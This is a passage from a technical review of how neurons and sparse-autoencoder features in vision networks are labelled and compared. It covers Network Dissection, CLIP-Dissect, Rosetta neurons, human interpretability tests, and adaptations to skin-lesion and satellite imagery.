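The labels for the two ResNet-50s should be scored on the same images. Researchers could score both networks' labels on ImageNet's photographs and then on those of Places365. If the scene network's labels did worse on both sets, the images could not be the reason for the difference. If each network's labels did better on images like those it was trained on, the comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues would mix that effect with label quality.

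Both networks also need the same candidate labels, from a list that suits both, such as the combined class names of ImageNet and Places365. LINE would need starting names from this list. The helper models, their instructions and the source of the concept vector should stay the same too. A single SigLIP model may not be equally accurate on objects and scenes, so its estimates should be checked against the known classes of each dataset.

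Comparing architectures requires the same training images, a similar position in the network and a stated rule for turning a channel or a set of patch vectors into one number. Even then, the spread of activations will differ, so each network needs its own reference scores. Shuffling the labels among a layer's neurons shows what wrong labels score there. The best score that any available method or candidate label reaches for a neuron is a lower bound on the highest possible score. A method that reaches 90% of that best score on a ResNet but only 50% on a transformer has probably missed better labels on the transformer, whatever the raw scores are.

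## Surveys of how many neurons can be named in each network

A labelling method can score lower on one network than on another because fewer of that network's neurons respond to a single nameable thing. Several studies have tried to measure this difference by applying one procedure to many networks and counting the neurons that pass. The count misses neurons that the procedure's images, vocabulary or cut-off fail to capture, so a higher count means more nameable neurons only if the procedure suits both networks equally well.

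### Concept detectors in convolutional networks

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the convolutional classifiers AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. They trained each on ImageNet and on one or both of two related sets of scene pictures, Places365 and Places205, the latter with 205 classes. For each layer they counted the "unique detectors", the different concepts that at least one neuron detects with an IoU above 0.04. Several neurons often detect the same concept. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, 81 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer detected objects, but they covered only 40 different objects.

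The project page for *Network Dissection* ranks architectures from most to least interpretable as ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and training datasets as Places365, Places205 and ImageNet. AlexNets trained without class labels, for example by colouring grey pictures or solving image puzzles, varied widely, but all were much less interpretable than the classifiers. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cut-off alters the counts but not the order of the networks.

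The ranking of architectures by number of different concepts partly reflects their width. ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels in its last layer and AlexNet has 256, so ResNet-152 has eight times as many chances to match a concept. Width isn't the only factor, because VGG-16 ranks above GoogLeNet despite having half as many channels in its last layer (512 against 1,024). The ranking also doesn't show what share of each network's neurons can be named.

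People estimated the share of neurons that could be named in one network, an AlexNet trained on Places205. Raters wrote short descriptions of its neurons, and other raters checked whether the descriptions were valid. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, sorts the nameable neurons by kind of concept. The last column shows how often raters accepted Network Dissection's label for a nameable neuron.

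| Layer | Neurons | Nameable | Colours, textures | Materials, parts | Objects | Scenes | Label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 55 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 98 | 2 | 22 | 4 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 108 | 15 | 109 | 15 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 91 | 26 | 127 | 14 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 35 | 24 | 114 | 21 | 71% |

From the first layer to the last, the share of nameable neurons rises by 17 points, while the share with an acceptable label from Network Dissection rises from about 22% of all neurons to 54%. Broden has only 11 colours and 47 textures, and Bau and colleagues note that these suit only a minority of the first layer's neurons. The automatic labels therefore make early layers look much harder to name than they are.

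### Whether Broden favours scene networks

Broden has 1,197 concepts, of which 468 are scenes, including most of the Places365 class names. If a Places365 network has a neuron for bedrooms, Broden has a label for it. An ImageNet network may have separate neurons for ten dog breeds, but Broden has no labels for breeds, so together the ten neurons could add at most one unique detector, "dog", to the count.

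The scene labels alone probably don't explain why the Places networks lead. In the table, only 21 of the 194 nameable neurons in AlexNet's last layer respond to scenes and more than half respond to objects, although the network learned to classify scenes. But Broden's object labels may also favour scene networks, because many come from ADE, a collection of annotated scenes full of furniture and buildings. Recounting without the 468 scene labels would therefore remove only part of the bias.

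Bau and colleagues call IoU an objective score that is "comparable across networks", but they also warn that a neuron scores poorly if its concept is missing from Broden. The warning matters more here because the concepts missing from Broden differ between the two training datasets.

Two results that don't depend on Broden's labels make it doubtful that training on scenes produces more nameable neurons in general. MILAN's annotators agreed with one another less on the Places365 ResNet-152 than on the ImageNet one. Oikarinen and Weng counted a smaller share of interpretable neurons in their Places365 network than in their ImageNet network, though the Places365 network was a shallower ResNet. Neither study measured exactly what Bau and colleagues counted.

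### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to name single neurons at all. Earlier work had suggested that a random mixture of neurons is as easy to interpret as a single neuron. To check this, they took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205 and replaced them with 256 mixtures:

r = Q · f(x)

f(x) is the vector of original activations, and Q is a random rotation, a matrix that mixes the coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. Multiplying r by the transpose of Q recovers f(x), so the rest of the network can make the same predictions as before.

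The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and a smaller rotation caused a smaller loss. To see why, suppose one neuron responds to dogs and another to cars. After a rotation by 45 degrees, one new neuron responds to both dogs and cars, and the other is positive for dogs and negative for cars. The layer still contains the same information, but neither new neuron has a simple name.

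A low count can therefore mean that a network's concepts lie along directions other than its neurons. This may matter for transformers, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in BERT for random directions about as often as for single coordinates. Their test differs from the one used on AlexNet, but the result suggests that the coordinates of a transformer's summary vector are no easier to interpret than other directions, unlike AlexNet's channels. If so, there are probably fewer nameable neurons among these coordinates than among a transformer's MLP units, each of which passes through its own non-linear function.

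### CLIP-Dissect on four vision transformers

Network Dissection's surveys covered only convolutional networks. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used CLIP-Dissect to label every layer of four vision transformers and compared them with an ImageNet ResNet-50. The transformers have the same architecture but different training:

- The supervised ViT learned to classify ImageNet-21k.
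- DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, learned from 142 million images without labels.
- MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images.
- CLIP's image encoder learned from pairs of images and texts.

The neurons were the 768 outputs of the MLP in each of the 12 blocks, not the MLP's inner units or the coordinates of the encoder output. The probing images were the ImageNet validation set and Broden, and the vocabulary was the usual 20,000 English words.

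CLIP-Dissect always returns a label, so Dorszewski and colleagues needed a rule for discarding poor ones. Oikarinen and Weng had suggested a fixed cut-off of 0.16 for the similarity between neuron and label. Dorszewski and colleagues point out that this similarity depends on the probing images and the vocabulary, so they instead kept the neurons whose similarity was above the average for their layer.

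| Network | Average cut-off | Neurons above it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.17 | 317 of 768 per layer (41%) |
| DINOv2 | 0.21 | 323 of 768 per layer (42%) |
| CLIP | 0.17 | 309 of 768 per layer (40%) |
| MAE | 0.17 | 331 of 768 per layer (43%) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 1,649 of 3,904 in five layers (42%) |

The shares are almost equal because the rule sets the cut-off relative to each layer's average similarity. If every similarity in a layer doubled, the average would double too and the same neurons would pass. The last column therefore can't show that transformers and ResNets have equally many nameable neurons. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge this and say that DINOv2 would stand out with more concepts under a fixed cut-off.

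The cut-offs themselves are more informative, since each is an average similarity. DINOv2 has the same average as the ResNet-50, and the other three transformers have lower averages. By this measure, differences in training among transformers matter as much as switching from a ResNet to one of the lower-scoring transformers. But CLIP-Dissect's similarity also depends on the other neurons in the layer, so a difference of 0.04 is hard to interpret.

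The rule is less of a problem for the study's main question, which is how the labels change with depth. In all four transformers, the labels begin with colours. Textures and materials are most common in early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominate the late ones. The transformers might not have shown this progression, because attention lets them combine information from the whole image in the first block. The ResNet-50 follows the same progression, but its middle layers have more texture neurons and fewer object and nature neurons than the transformers' middle layers.

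The number of different labels also grows with depth, from fewer than 100 in early layers to roughly twice as many in late ones. Part of this growth may come from the available vocabulary, since 449 of the 1,450 words that remained as labels are objects or machines and only 45 are colours. Two neurons that prefer slightly different greens will probably share a label, whereas neurons for violins and telescopes will not. In the supervised ViT's first layer, 19 neurons have the label "green".

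When Dorszewski and colleagues retrained three of the transformers on narrower datasets, to recognise either 200 bird species or eight kinds of blood cell, the late layers had fewer different labels on average. They interpret this as the networks losing concepts that the new tasks don't require. However, the probing set they describe contains ImageNet and Broden pictures, which show few of the details that distinguish blood cells. A neuron that had learned such a detail could easily receive a vague or repeated label.

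### Neurons that recur in other networks

Neuron numbers don't correspond between separately trained networks, but the networks may still contain neurons that behave alike. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, study such pairs, which they call Rosetta neurons. The method for finding them uses no labels:

1. Run the same images through both networks and record every MLP unit's activation at each position, aligned to a common grid.
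2. Compute the Pearson correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the other.
3. Keep a pair only if each unit is the other's closest match.

For vision, they matched image generators with three families of image-recognition transformers: OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio. The images were 50,000 generated pictures of ImageNet's classes. The number of matches grew with network size according to

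matches = c · x^α

where x is the average number of neurons in the two networks, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by 60%. Language models followed the same pattern. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend.

To test whether the matched neurons are easier to name, the researchers showed GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where in each image the neuron was active. They asked it whether the neuron responded to one coherent visual feature. For each size of OpenCLIP, GPT-5.4 judged five groups of 100 matched neurons and five comparable groups of other neurons. As model size increased, the share judged coherent rose among the matched neurons and fell among the others.

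Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The feature with rank r has an importance proportional to r^−β, and its isolation s measures how far a single neuron responds to it and nothing else. The network gains most from isolating important features, but each further improvement of the same feature brings less. The best allocation is

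s(r) = (r₀ ÷ r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 for all other features

The limit r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. If β is 2, a network with 100 times as many neurons isolates only ten times as many features. The larger network also isolates the smaller network's features much more cleanly. If r₀ rises from 100 to 1,000, for example, the isolation of the feature with rank 50 rises from 3 to 399.

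The power law in the number of matches isn't strong evidence for the model, because the model already assumes a power law for importance. Its prediction that the two groups of neurons diverge is a better test. But GPT-5.4 judged each neuron only by its top-activating images, which can look coherent even when the rest of the neuron's activity is not. Dravid and colleagues treat its judgements as a proxy for trends in whole groups.

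An effect of network size on labelling can therefore be mistaken for an effect of architecture. For example, a transformer may have a lower share of nameable neurons than a much smaller ResNet simply because it is larger. The matched neurons are also the ones whose labels should carry over to another network, since both neurons in a pair respond to much the same images.

An experiment with language models tested whether such a neuron keeps its meaning on new data. The researchers picked a matched neuron that had responded to JavaScript in a general text collection and used it to find JavaScript in a separate collection of code. It recovered almost all of the JavaScript, with an F1 score of 0.98. A labelling method could have given the same "JavaScript" label to an unmatched neuron that had also responded to JavaScript, but that neuron scored only 0.09, barely better than random selection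 at 0.06.

### Human tests that need no labels

A survey can avoid the problem of vocabulary by asking people to predict a neuron's behaviour instead of naming it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) did this for nine networks, with about 84 random neurons from each. Participants saw nine images that activate a neuron most and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new images activates it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

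The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. ResNet-50 and ViT-B each appeared in two versions, one trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and the other on 400 million image-text pairs. Participants were right about 80% of the time on every network. ConvNeXt and ViT scored lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Neither a larger network nor more training data made a clear difference to participants' accuracy.

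The average over random neurons could hide the drift that Dravid and colleagues found, because matched neurons that become clearer would offset others that become less clear. The ranges of model size also barely overlap, since the smallest vision models in the 2026 study have about 80 million parameters.

The 80% figure depends on an easy task, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the neuron most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two ResNet-50s by choosing new images with less extreme activations, and accuracy dropped sharply at the first step, the 99th percentile. Similarly, CLIP-Dissect's labels fit loosely for images further down a neuron's ranking.

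Testing every neuron in GoogLeNet with such experiments would cost around $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced the participants with a program that chooses between the new images by how similar they look to the examples. The program's average confidence in the right answer is the neuron's score. The companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that these scores reproduce the human study's ranking of networks.

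Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) say in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the differences between networks in the automated study come mostly from a minority of neurons that are very hard to interpret. If they are right, one network could have a lower average label score than another even though their typical neurons are equally easy to label.

Another automatic survey found a clearer difference between architectures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* scores neurons by properties of their example images, such as how clearly the images share a theme. Vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower. Training settings also affected the scores, and a penalty that encourages sparse activity improved them overall.

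### Different chance levels

In the 2023 human test, participants can sometimes find the right image by elimination, because the least activating examples show what the neuron does not respond to. This flaw affects the comparison of architectures. Colin and colleagues replaced the most activating examples with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

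In the original test, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for the transformer, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. That conclusion depends on subtraction, but the ResNet's higher baseline also leaves it less room for improvement. Both networks achieve about 57% of their possible gain (23 ÷ 40 for the ResNet and 26.4 ÷ 46.4 for the transformer). The correction removes the ResNet's lead but hardly shows that the transformer is better.

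Colin and colleagues then designed a test without this shortcut and used it on six vision transformers. They tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, because neurons are often polysemantic. After seeing a feature's top images, participants either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in their own words. In the click test, 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

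| Transformer | Click test | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All but the first are transformers of the same size, yet the click score ranges from 71 to 86. The supervised ViT-B/16 scores highest, and a network's performance on tasks such as classification doesn't predict its score. This is further evidence that "transformer" is too broad a category for predicting how nameable a network's units are. The images may favour the supervised networks, though. The autoencoders were trained on ImageNet images, and the researchers chose features that matter for recognising its classes. The other four networks were trained on much broader collections and may have clear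 features for things that ImageNet rarely shows.

The networks with more localised features also scored higher on the click test (rank correlation 0.91), which makes sense because a small active region gives people something definite to point to. With only six networks, this is suggestive at best, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between localised activity and interpretability when they compared single neurons.

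DINOv2 comes last in both the click test and agreement, although it had the highest CLIP-Dissect similarity of the four transformers in *From Colors to Classes*. Dorszewski and colleagues had suggested that its neurons might be more specialised. The results could conflict because one study tested neurons and the other tested autoencoder features, or because the tests themselves differ. CLIP-Dissect's similarity depends on a neuron's top images, and participants who had seen the top images for each network's features were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, but also least likely to agree with one another.

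## Tests on medical and satellite images

Networks trained on skin lesions or satellite images are harder to label, because helper models such as CLIP may have learned neither the images nor the words that describe them. CLIP-Dissect's accuracy halved when an ImageNet network was probed with CIFAR-100's small images, even though CLIP had learned what ImageNet classes such as herons and huskies look like.

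Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge this problem for CLIP-Dissect and give astronomical images as an example. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge it for LINE and say that medical and satellite imaging may lack the language models and image generators the method needs.

### How Contrastive Semantic Projection works

Bouanani and colleagues introduced Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), which extends an earlier method called SemanticLens. SemanticLens averages the CLIP vectors of a neuron's top images and returns the label whose text vector best matches the average. The average also includes things that the images share by accident. If a neuron responds to cartons and most of the cartons in its top images contain cats, SemanticLens may label it "cat".

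CSP pairs each top image with a contrastive image, which is the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, among those that activate the neuron less than average. It then gives a vision-language model nine top images next to their contrastive images and prompts it for three concepts that appear in all the top images and none of the contrastive ones. CSP adds these concepts to the list of candidate labels.

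CSP then uses the same kind of pairs to choose a label. For each pair it computes

v = p − γ · (p · n) · n

where p is the CLIP vector of the top image, n is that of the contrastive image, and both have length 1. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to subtract.

Suppose CLIP's space had only two directions, "carton" and "cat". A picture of a cat in a carton is (0.6, 0.8), and a contrastive picture of a cat alone is (0, 1). At first, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" 0.6. The two pictures have a similarity of 0.8, so with γ = 1, CSP subtracts 0.8 × (0, 1) from the first picture. This leaves (0.6, 0), and "carton" now scores higher. With γ = 0.5 the result is (0.6, 0.4), and "carton" still scores higher. CSP adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to top images with higher activations, and picks the label that best matches the sum.

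On natural images, CSP's labels did slightly better than CLIP-Dissect's. When the candidate labels included contrastive suggestions, pictures generated from CSP's labels activated the ResNet-50's neurons at 41% of their maximum, compared with 39% for CLIP-Dissect's. CSP also labelled one feature "spider web", where the methods without contrastive images chose a kind of spider.

The subtraction can remove too much. For another feature, the top images showed elephants and the contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat. With γ = 1, CSP removed most of the animal-related content and returned "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it returned "African elephant".

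### Features of a skin-lesion model

For the medical test, Bouanani and colleagues used WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's summary vector, using ISIC 2019, a collection of about 25,000 close-up photographs of benign and malignant lesions. They then labelled the 64 autoencoder features with the highest average activation.

The usual set-up needed several changes:

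- The basic vocabulary consisted of the eight diagnoses in ISIC 2019.
- The general vision-language models from the natural-image tests tended to suggest generic, non-medical labels, so GPT 5.2 took their place.
- No image generator was available for such pictures, which ruled out every test with generated images.
- The only remaining test was simulation, with DermLIP, a vision-language model for dermatology, in place of SigLIP.

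The next table gives the correlations between predicted and real activations. "Plain suggestions" come from the top images alone, and "contrastive suggestions" from both kinds of images. The last two columns are for a similar autoencoder on a general CLIP model, with the ImageNet-21k class names as the basic vocabulary.

| Method | Skin: diagnoses only | Skin: with plain suggestions | Skin: with contrastive suggestions | Natural: class names only | Natural: with contrastive suggestions |
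|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| SemanticLens | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Bouanani and colleagues report that contrastive suggestions raised the skin-lesion scores by 35% on average. The same calculation gives about 4% for the natural-image features in the table. This difference doesn't show that contrastive images are more useful in medicine, because the original skin-lesion labels were so limited that almost any sensible additions would have helped. There were only eight diagnoses to label 64 features, so many features had to share a label, and none could get a label for hair or for an imaging technique. After the additions, between 55 and 62 of the 64 features received a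 new label, depending on the method. At most 74 of the 200 natural-image features did, since thousands of class names were already available for them.

The 35% is also an average of percentage gains, and CSP with γ = 1 contributes most to it because it started from the lowest score. CLIP-Dissect gained only 6%. The best score rose from 0.21 without suggestions to 0.25 with them, and each score has a standard error of over 0.02. CSP's lead over CLIP-Dissect with contrastive suggestions (0.25 against 0.23) could easily be due to chance.

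CSP did poorly with γ = 1 because lesion photographs look so alike, with an average similarity of 0.96 between top and contrastive images. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector whose cosine similarity to the original top image is only 0.28, so most of the information about the image is lost. With γ = 0.5, the cosine similarity is still 0.97. In the natural-image tests with generated pictures, the best values of γ were 0.9 and 1, so a setting tuned on ImageNet would have been a bad choice for skin lesions, although the two tests also used different scores.

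Two examples show what the contrastive images contribute. The top images of one feature all contained hair, and every method chose "hair shafts present" from the plain suggestions. With contrastive suggestions, CSP and SemanticLens chose "dense scalp hairs", while CLIP-Dissect switched to an unrelated label. For another feature, several methods returned "trichoscopic close-up", a term for magnified pictures of hair and scalp. The contrastive images were close-ups of the same kind, so the technique could not be what activated the feature. CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

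It is unknown whether a dermatologist would accept these labels. The researchers acknowledge that labels can score well without being intuitive, and that in specialised fields experts need to judge how useful the labels are.

### Neurons in land-cover networks

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* applies DnD to two networks used to classify land in images taken from above. The first, Tile2Vec, is a modified ResNet-18 trained without class labels on aerial photographs of the United States. It was trained to give neighbouring tiles of land more similar vectors than distant tiles. A separate classifier then uses the vectors to predict one of 27 types of land cover, such as tomatoes.

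The main adaptation was to instruct GPT to give a label related to landscapes or satellite imagery, to focus on colours, textures and patterns, and to be confident and not vague. With an instruction like this, GPT will produce plausible landscape terms even if BLIP's captions of the aerial photographs are poor.

In one layer, the researchers grouped neurons with similar labels. Larger groups tended to have clear concepts, while smaller ones had vague or irrelevant labels. No group matched the broad classes for shrubland or for water and wetlands. Water and wetlands make up only about 0.3% of the images, so learning to recognise them may not have improved the network's performance much in training.

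The researchers treated a neuron as uninterpretable if its concept matched no other neuron's. They removed all such neurons from a layer and measured the accuracy of the land-cover predictions, once with the original classifier and once with a classifier retrained after the removal. They did not ask people to rate the labels. The intact network's accuracy was 71.6%, and a network with no neurons left scored 36.0% by always predicting tomatoes.

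| Layer | Share removed | Retrained: chosen by label | Retrained: random | Original: chosen by label | Original: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 71.1% | 69.3% | 51.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 27% | 71.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 66.6% |
| 4 | 59% (51% with the original classifier) | 72.0% | 70.0% | 56.0% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 56% (57% with the original classifier) | 71.8% | 71.0% | 60.5% | 56.0% |

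Removing neurons by label did less harm than removing random ones in all ten comparisons, so the labels contain some information about the neurons. However, the claim that many of the removed neurons don't contribute to the classification is too strong, because accuracy with the original classifier fell by 11 to 22 points in every layer but the third. The retrained classifier could make up for the missing neurons by relying on others.

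This check also can't show that the labels are correct. If DnD had called every forest neuron "ploughed field" and every field neuron "dense forest", the groups and accuracies would have been the same. The groups might only reflect similarities between the neurons' top images. Among the output neurons of the ImageNet ResNet-50, pairs with more similar top images also tended to get more similar DnD labels (correlation 0.44).

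The second network was a ResNet-50 trained on the EuroSAT satellite images. The probing set combined images from EuroSAT, ImageNet and Broden. In the last block, 42% of the neurons received labels about fishing and another 30% received "pink" or "purple". Removing the fishing neurons did not change the accuracy of any class. Removing the pink and purple ones lowered average accuracy from 95% to 24%, with accuracy falling to zero for six of the ten classes, including forest and pasture.

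The researchers conclude that the fishing neurons are irrelevant to the task and that the network relies on a spurious link between pink or purple and certain classes. But the labels may be wrong, since it would be odd for a network trained on satellite images to have over 800 neurons that detect fishing. If many of these neurons output zero on every image, their "top" images would be an arbitrary selection, perhaps the same for all of them, and DnD would give them similar labels. Removing them would then change nothing. Alternatively, the neurons might respond only to the ordinary photographs in the probing set, which the network never receives in normal use. Checking how often they are active on EuroSAT images would help settle this.

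The experiment does not compare removing the neurons labelled pink and purple with removing an equal number of other active neurons. The fall in accuracy shows that the network's accuracy depends on these neurons, but not that they detect pink or purple.

People can also name such units directly. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) studies location encoders, networks that turn geographic coordinates into vectors, and interprets autoencoder features from their top images. Some features respond to rainforests in the Amazon basin or deserts in Australia, and others to visual artefacts in satellite images around Greenland. These features would be hard to label automatically with a general helper model. CLIP might recognise a desert, but the picture alone may not show that it is in Australia, and a list of common English words has no entry for satellite image artefacts.

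### General and specialised helper models

The skin-lesion and land-cover studies show that researchers can adapt a labelling method to a new field by changing its helper models, vocabulary or instructions. They can't show how much worse the labels are than those for natural images. The best correlation was 0.25 on the skin-lesion features and 0.35 on the natural-image ones, but the features, images, vocabulary and judging model all differed. Ji and colleagues found lower scores on EuroSAT than on Places365, but that comparison has a similar problem.

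A more informative test would label the same neurons with both a general and a specialised helper model. The skin-lesion study nearly does this when it replaces the general vision-language models, but it doesn't report scores for the labels those models suggested. GPT 5.2 is also a general model, so a more capable general model may sometimes be enough to suggest medical terms.

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) adapts CLIP-Dissect to mammograms (breast X-rays). It uses Mammo-CLIP, a CLIP-like model for mammography, and a list of mammography concepts chosen with clinical knowledge. Oikarinen and Weng had suggested this kind of replacement for specialised images. A better vocabulary alone can raise scores considerably, so measuring how much the specialised model contributes would also require running general CLIP with the same list of concepts.

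Specialised vocabularies can also come from clinical rules. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* labels neurons of a VGG-16 trained on ISIC 2019 with terms based mostly on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma. The terms include "irregular dark streaks" and "atypical pigment network". Such a list limits labels to terms doctors use, but it would miss a neuron that responds to something outside the rule, such as hair or a mark on the photograph.

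The same study had to reduce the number of example images per neuron from 30 to 20 because its test set has only 2,533 images, compared with 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. Small collections are a particular problem for CLIP-Dissect, which uses the top 100 images by default. That would be only 0.2% of the ImageNet set but 4% of the lesion images, and images that far down a neuron's ranking often have little to do with its label.

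A specialised helper model may also be too closely related to the target network. In the skin-lesion study, WhyLesion-CLIP appears to have supplied both the features and the image vectors for labelling them. If it had learned to associate rulers with melanoma, it would place pictures of rulers close to that word, and a feature that responds to rulers could get the label "melanoma". Judging the labels with DermLIP might reveal the mistake, but not if DermLIP had learned the same association from similar photographs. Output neurons would provide a check without a judging model, but a classifier trained on ISIC 2019's eight diagnoses has only eight of them, so a single wrong label would change the accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.
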